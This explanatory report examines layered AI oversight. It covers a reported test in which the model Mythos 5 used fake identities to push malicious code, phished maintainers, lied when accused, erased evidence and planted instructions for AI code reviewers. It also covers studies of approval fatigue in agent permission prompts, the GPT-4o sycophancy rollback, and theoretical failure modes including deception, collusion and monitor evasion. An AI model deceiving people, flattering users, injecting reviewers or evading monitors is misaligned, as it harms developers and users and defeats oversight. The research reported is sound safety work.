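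In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then found a public software project that it mistakenly associated with its target. It submitted a change containing malicious code, endorsed the change from another fake account and emailed the maintainers under false names. Willison (2026), a programmer quoting AISI's technical report, reproduces a message in which one fake account thanked another for its "independent verification".

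A member of the public became suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malicious. Mythos 5 briefly gained access to that environment, so running the code on an ordinary computer could have been dangerous. The model denied the accusation. It then rewrote its code history to remove evidence and arranged more fake endorsements, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The maintainer still refused the change.

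XenoSpectrum reports that the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI credits a maintainer with catching the code, while The Record credits the GitHub user who warned about it. Both may be right. If the maintainer had already seen the problem, two people caught it separately; otherwise, the refusal may have depended on one stranger's willingness to test the code. The institute thought the margin had been narrow in several cases.

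### What the replays found

In October, AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had done this. They replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, when the model was working from a summary of what it had done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the responses so that nothing could reach the real internet.

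Mythos 5 attempted or prepared a further attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attempted or prepared one in three of 25 runs.

They separately asked the model what it thought of the situation. Once the summary contained about four of the additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. An overseer who asked Mythos 5 this would have got the right answer but still mispredicted what it would do. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

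Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion would let it finish its task. This could weaken checks that rely on reading that reasoning. Anthropic had found that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's explanation made its actions seem acceptable. The monitor would then have inherited its judgment from the model it was meant to check.

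The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models almost never tried to deliver malicious code. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. When Mythos 5 held back, practical obstacles were the main reason, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

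### What changes when software applies the pressure

Tan spent more than two years on one project. The timeline Willison gives for Mythos 5's attempt covers less than a day and a half. If someone can create a convincing identity in minutes, the number of people who support a change is very weak evidence about it, because one attacker with five accounts can produce five endorsements on demand.

Human attackers could already use false identities to pressure a maintainer, as the complaints to Collin probably show. Software makes it easier to add identities and approach many maintainers at once. An attacker who tries hundreds may succeed somewhere even if few give in. Maintainers would lower those odds by warning each other.

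Agents working separately can still end up helping each other. In the AISI test, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

An AI reviewer could help an overworked maintainer read more code, but an attacker may be able to influence the reviewer too. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found five in which the model had anticipated an AI review and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. If many projects use the same reviewing model, an instruction that works on the reviewer in one project could work in all of them.

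Refusing can also be unpleasant. Anthropic (2026) describes a separate case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code. The agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. Collin faced a few critical accounts on a mailing list, and a maintainer in his position could now face many more.

Mythos 5 was much less subtle than Tan. It used new accounts to push code on strangers, whereas Tan had done useful work for years before abusing Collin's trust. The incident does not show that software can earn that kind of trust, although an agent that can write good code may do the work more easily than a person. It also does not show how often models would act this way in ordinary use with their usual safeguards on.

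The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a first attempt would fail half the time even if maintainers accepted half of all such changes.

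## AI agents whose risky actions all go to one user for approval

Someone using an AI agent has to judge what their own software is about to do, sometimes hundreds of times a day, whereas a maintainer like Collin has to judge code from strangers.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, together with the software around it. Part of that software, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an e-mail, and can pause until a person approves.

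Agents for programming and office work sometimes delete the wrong files, send out private data or do more than the user wanted, so developers add several checks. But the same user often writes the rules, answers the approval prompts, loosens the limits on the agent's access and reviews the result.

### Five checks and the user's part in each

Products differ in which of these checks they include and which are on from the start.

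| Check | What it does | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Allow some actions, block others and require approval for the rest | Adds rules to the built-in ones |
| Classifier | Uses an AI model to flag or block risky actions | Gives the instructions that it compares actions with, and can often turn it off |
| Approval prompt | Pauses the agent before an action | Approves or refuses |
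| Sandbox | Confines commands to certain files and networks | Often turns it on, and may let commands run outside it |
| Later review | Shows what the agent changed | Decides what to keep |

Suppose a developer tires of approving Python commands one by one and writes a rule that allows them all. The agent later runs a Python script that would delete files outside the project. The sandbox blocks the script, and the harness offers to run it again without the sandbox. The developer wants the task finished and agrees. Afterwards the developer reviews the changes inside the project and, satisfied, keeps them. The command approvals, the sandbox, the prompt to rerun the script and the final review have all failed because one person believed that the agent was doing something harmless.

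Many users loosen the checks in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

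Sandboxes are easy to loosen too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Three left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on. Two turned it on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it, and one had no sandbox.

Users of office agents may be wrong to think that every risky action will produce a prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer. Most either prompted the user often or relied on automatic review that the user could barely see or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", an e-mail draft once went through without a prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

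Some checks add protection that does not depend on the user's judgment, as long as the user cannot switch them off. The companies that make the agents write the built-in rules and train the classifiers, and an employer can fix some settings for all its staff.

### 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm.

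They attributed the problems in the reports to the model, the harness and the user, and a report could have more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, for example because it deleted files it should have renamed. The harness was a cause in 218, often because a rule blocked one way of changing a file but left another open.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information (some reports had both problems). One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

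Reading carefully would not have helped much with some of the prompts. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Users who read only the command are all missing the same information, as Bybit's signers were when they relied on the website.

More of these reports involved faults in the harness than problems with user review, so user review was only part of the problem. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm or how often users prevent it, because people seldom post about actions they refused and are more likely to post about dramatic losses than small ones.

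### How carefully users read the prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

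About 77% of respondents said they paid closer attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This extra care helps only if the user can tell from the prompt that the action is dangerous.

The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of themselves, and people may overstate how careful they are. One interviewee, facing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

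Anthropic's records show that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were not simply agreeing to everything. The records don't show how carefully users read the requests.

An approval rate of 97% may be reasonable if at least 97% of the actions are harmless. Testing whether users would notice a harmful action requires showing them one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

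The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. But people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which might explain part of the fall. The testers were also working on practice projects, where they had less to lose than in their own work.

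Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught six of the 116 that it allowed, so their miss rate was about 95% on the commands the classifier missed, compared with 86% on all the commands. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have cut the share of commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

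### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, each extra prompt, even one about a dangerous action, leaves the user with less attention for the prompts that follow.

In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An AI model scored most of them for risk, and simple rules scored the clear cases. The simulated harness sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and let the others run. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

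r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of prompts the reviewer has dealt with and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

With that capacity, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when it sent every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Sending too few actions was also harmful, because dangerous actions with low risk scores ran without review.

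Turan simulated reviewers instead of studying real ones, and the result follows from the assumption that they tire in this way. Turan also labelled about two-thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The percentages therefore have little bearing on any real product, but the warning applies wherever reviewers' attention falls steeply enough.

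Results from Anthropic's testers give some support to the assumption that reviewers become less careful over time, but not to the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Even if the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in the session, they would have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Spacing out the prompts may not be enough if users also cannot recognise danger.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between covering more actions and keeping the user attentive. Suppose one system shows the user five prompts a day. Its prompts cover 80% of harmful actions, and the user reads carefully enough to catch 90% of those, so the system stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful actions. Another system shows 300 prompts a day that cover every harmful action, but the user catches only 30% of them, so it stops 30%.

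The system with 300 prompts would do better than the one with five only if the user's catch rate stayed above 72%. The five-prompt system depends heavily on choosing the right actions to show the user. If its prompts included the harmful action only a third of the time, it too would stop just 30% of harmful actions.

### Automatic approval of low-risk actions

One response is to stop asking the user about actions that are probably safe. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without asking. It applies the user's narrower permission rules but ignores the broadest ones, such as a rule allowing every Python program. A classifier, which is also a Claude model, checks the remaining actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

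The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This guards against the classifier inheriting the agent's judgment, as a monitor might have done by accepting Mythos 5's reasons for its actions.

In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, but its accuracy still depends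 on how clearly the user gives instructions.

Later evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But nobody assigned users to a mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

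Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user, who may be impatient to see the task done, then has to decide what to approve for an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions classified as dangerous. An organisation could send such cases to somebody who gains nothing from finishing the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends running the mode in an isolated environment, but the user usually has to set that up.

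A classifier that refers every risky action to the user offers less protection than one that blocks the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

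One group of participants approved or refused every action themselves and let through 40% of the seven excessive ones. For another group, an AI reviewer handled eight routine actions and correctly referred all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Each of the reviewer's warnings still left the decision to the same person. Some participants may have been happy to have the lounge pass, so some approvals may not have been lapses.

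A third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. The group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for participants who decided on every action. Yan added extra participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly randomised.

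### Prompts that show consequences

Better information can help a user who is willing to read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no sign of the problem.

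The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt and had each person make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The approval rate was 24.2% with the fourth version, which contained the same facts as the log but summed up the consequence beside the decision buttons.

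Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of the summary is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, its estimated effect was a reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People also approved slightly fewer safe actions with the summary (85.8%) than with the plain prompt (91.7%).

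The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 300 prompts would take two and three-quarter hours. Each participant made only 12 decisions after two practice ones, so the experiment could not show whether people would keep reading through a long working day.

A clear summary also gives the user something else to rely on. In a separate test, the program that traced where the information came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses one, the user may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Even when the summary is right, the same user decides, and people in the experiment still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

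### Users who approve more and interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026 on how often Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users may have found a better way to oversee the agent rather than given up on oversight.

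More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users learning how to change the setting.

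This is the best evidence that a high approval rate can coexist with active supervision. But the figures are averages, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve everything. Users may also interrupt to redirect the work without having noticed anything dangerous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

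To interrupt an agent, the user also has to be watching at the right moment, and an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can react. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, to make later review more useful. It holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. A leaked password cannot be taken back, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer decisions from the user than the ordinary setup, and agents succeeded just as often.

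The researchers also tried it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and they would have become permanent unless the user spotted them in the final review.

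## A ChatGPT update trained and tested on the same user approval

Users of AI agents approve actions one at a time, but people's approval can also shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which ones they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give responses the reward model scores highly. This makes chatbots much more useful, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. But if people prefer a response for a bad reason, the model learns to give more responses like it.

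In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

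OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

### What each layer measured

The training reward determines what a model learns, and the other layers test the result before release.

| Layer | What it measured | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
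| Training reward | A mix of signals, such as whether responses were correct and safe and whether users liked them | Pushed the model towards agreeing with users |
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to put it on the shortlist |
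| Trial with a sample of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | Whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended | Some felt that something was off |

None of OpenAI's automated pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its guidelines told models to avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so it was feasible. This gap in coverage would have been a problem even if all the other layers had been independent. It doesn't explain why the trial, which did look at how people responded to the model, had results that favoured the update.

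### The same approval in training and in the trial

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

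A modest change in weighting can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training makes each response more likely the higher its reward. Suppose that all responses agreeing with a mistaken user earn one reward and all responses correcting the user earn another. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

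where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

Adding one reward could reverse the direction of training, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time. Its main reward scores corrections one point higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement two points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, agreement scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4), and with β = 5 training cuts the rate of agreement to about 5%. If the main reward has only 60% of the weight, agreement scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2), and training raises the rate to about 54%.

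OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. The trial therefore measured much the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. For any flattery that people enjoy, the trial's conditional miss rate would be close to 100%. A larger trial would not have lowered that rate, because it would only have measured the same enjoyment more precisely.

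The trial also had a weak baseline. It compared the new version with the current one, so if each update flatters people slightly more than the last, each can pass its trial. This may already have been happening, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

Waiting longer before asking people what they think may not solve the problem. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. Those who had talked to a flattering AI about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again, which a company that counted return visits would have taken as a success.

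Still, users exposed the flattery within two days of the release by complaining publicly and posting examples. OpenAI could learn much more from these than from an average rating, which can also hide a minority who strongly dislike a change. If OpenAI had asked a few hundred people in the trial to describe what bothered them, it might have learned about the problem before releasing the update to everyone else.

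### How much of the problem comes from human feedback

Human feedback rewards flattery in some cases but not others. For each question in a set where a user had suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. Agreeing earned a higher average score than correcting on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, the more responses the researchers generated before keeping the highest-scoring one, the more sycophantic the model became. On the other questions, the same procedure made it less sycophantic.

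They also conjectured that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. People with a misconception will tend to prefer a response that repeats it, while a separate rater may not share the misconception. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets users rate responses to their own prompts, so they may be rating responses that flatter them. The researchers did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, having someone else rate the responses would help even if that person were no more careful.

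Some sycophancy is present before any human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even the earliest versions shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor.

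The results were different for giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The earliest versions mostly kept their answers when told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the later versions gave up correct answers more often, including some trained only on example responses and not yet on anyone's preferences, so preference training cannot be the only cause. Removing the thumbs-up reward from GPT-4o would probably have reduced its sycophancy without eliminating it.

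### The testers' doubts

Before each release, OpenAI's expert testers talked to the new model at length, in what the company called a "vibe check". They judged the model against OpenAI's guidelines and their own sense of how it should behave, so their opinion did not come from users' ratings. Some of them thought this update felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the user trial had gone well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

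Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody turned that discussion into a formal objection.

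The testers' doubts deserved more weight than the trial because the trial could not distinguish a good update from a flattering one. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those but only 10% of the others. When testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is badly sycophantic rises from 10% to 40%. If users in the trial like both kinds equally, a positive trial result leaves that chance at 40%.

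It would be unreasonable to cancel every update that makes a tester uneasy, because people who have worked for years on a chatbot's voice may dislike any change to it, and they may disagree with each other. But OpenAI could have held this update for a week and tested it for flattery. The delay would have done little harm, since the previous version was still working.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a release even if user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and give direct feedback.

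Letting a behavioural concern block a release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because a favourable trial can then no longer outweigh the concern. The volunteers will help only if OpenAI reads what they write, since averaging their ratings would only measure the same user approval again.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. It kept that version partly because reverting to an earlier one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The harmful conversations they describe continued through the spring and summer, so withdrawing the April update did not end the danger.

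GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

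This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say whether the same program scored responses in both training and testing. If it did, the tests again relied on the same judgment as the training, and GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the program detects while keeping the kinds it misses. Outside researchers did find GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health, which is independent evidence on a narrower question.

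Later changes brought in judges other than the user. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress and added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By September 2026, OpenAI also had tests of a model's behaviour that could block even its use inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

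OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

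The industry as a whole has not solved sycophancy either. Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared within about 16 months of first being described, but that sycophancy was one of three that had grown (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*).

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, which raises the question of whether the industry's methods for making models safe fail independently. Dung and Mai (2026) compare seven techniques under seven conditions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released in October 2025. They call a condition a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

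Besides RLHF, the paper covers RLAIF, in which an AI gives feedback based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

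The remaining two differ more from current practice. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AIs to solve, and the combined result helps train a stronger AI.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai mark the technique as prone to failure in that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
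|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

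"Cost" means that developers are unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices safety requires, including lost performance. "Capability" covers AI that becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means that, early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims. "Collusion" means that AI systems work together against the people overseeing them. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. "Judging" means that evaluating a response is not much easier than producing it. "Generalisation" means that a model learns to behave well in training but acts dangerously in new situations.

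Four of the seven techniques (RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate) depend on judging an answer being easier than producing one. It often is, as when someone checks the solution to a puzzle, but finding a subtle error in a long legal argument may be as hard as writing the argument. In such cases all four techniques would be unreliable, even if different people supplied the judgments. An AI judge may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the model it assesses.

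RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are also the three techniques that Dung and Mai describe as easy to implement, because they fit the way companies already train models. They share five failure modes, and their rows differ only in that RLHF is not prone to collusion. A company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three layers.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive model that evades representation engineering, while representation engineering does not depend on human judgment as debate does. If developers can make the two work together, they would cover almost all the conditions. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model, so their argument is a reason to study the combination rather than rely on it.

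### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory and uncertain. Their entries record whether a technique might fail, but not how likely it is to fail. A technique with a 2% chance of failing in some condition gets the same mark as one with a 90% chance, if 2% is enough to matter.

Two techniques with the same mark may still protect each other if they fail on different models. The table shows where techniques might fail together, but it would take an experiment to establish whether they do.

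Some entries in the paper's table conflict with its text. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. The paper concludes that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but if the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. The text also counts extreme capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

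Dung and Mai are similarly inconsistent about their recommended pair, representation engineering and debate. In the discussion, they treat representation engineering as safe from bad generalisation, but in the table and detailed analysis they treat it as vulnerable. Debate is vulnerable too, so the pair shares at least one weakness. This is consistent with their claim that the two cover "almost all" the conditions, but they also call generalisation one of the most pressing problems in the field.

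The analysis covers only techniques that try to make the model itself safe. It leaves out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which can limit the harm from an unsafe model, although Dung and Mai consider them promising parts of a full defence. The table does not cover the user trial, the testers' doubts or the decision to withdraw the GPT-4o update. It also largely leaves out the original fault. Many of OpenAI's raters liked the flattery rather than finding it too difficult to judge, and none of the seven conditions quite describes that.

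### A capable adversary

One objection to Dung and Mai's approach is that it borrows from fields such as nuclear safety, where most hazards involve no planning. An AI system capable of deceiving its overseers might deliberately cause several failures at once, even if they would rarely coincide by chance. If so, finding techniques with different failure modes offers little reassurance, because the system can look for a way past each one.

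Suppose developers combine representation engineering, which early deception threatens, with debate, which collusion threatens. Suppose also that each threat has a 10% chance of arising and would defeat the technique it threatens. If the threats were independent, both techniques would fail 1% of the time. But a model that deceives its developers has a reason to collude with another model that could expose it. If deceptive models colluded 80% of the time, both techniques would fail 8% of the time.

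OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks when instructed to, which is some evidence that models can get past one kind of check when they try. The test measured what the model could do under instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests the model was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

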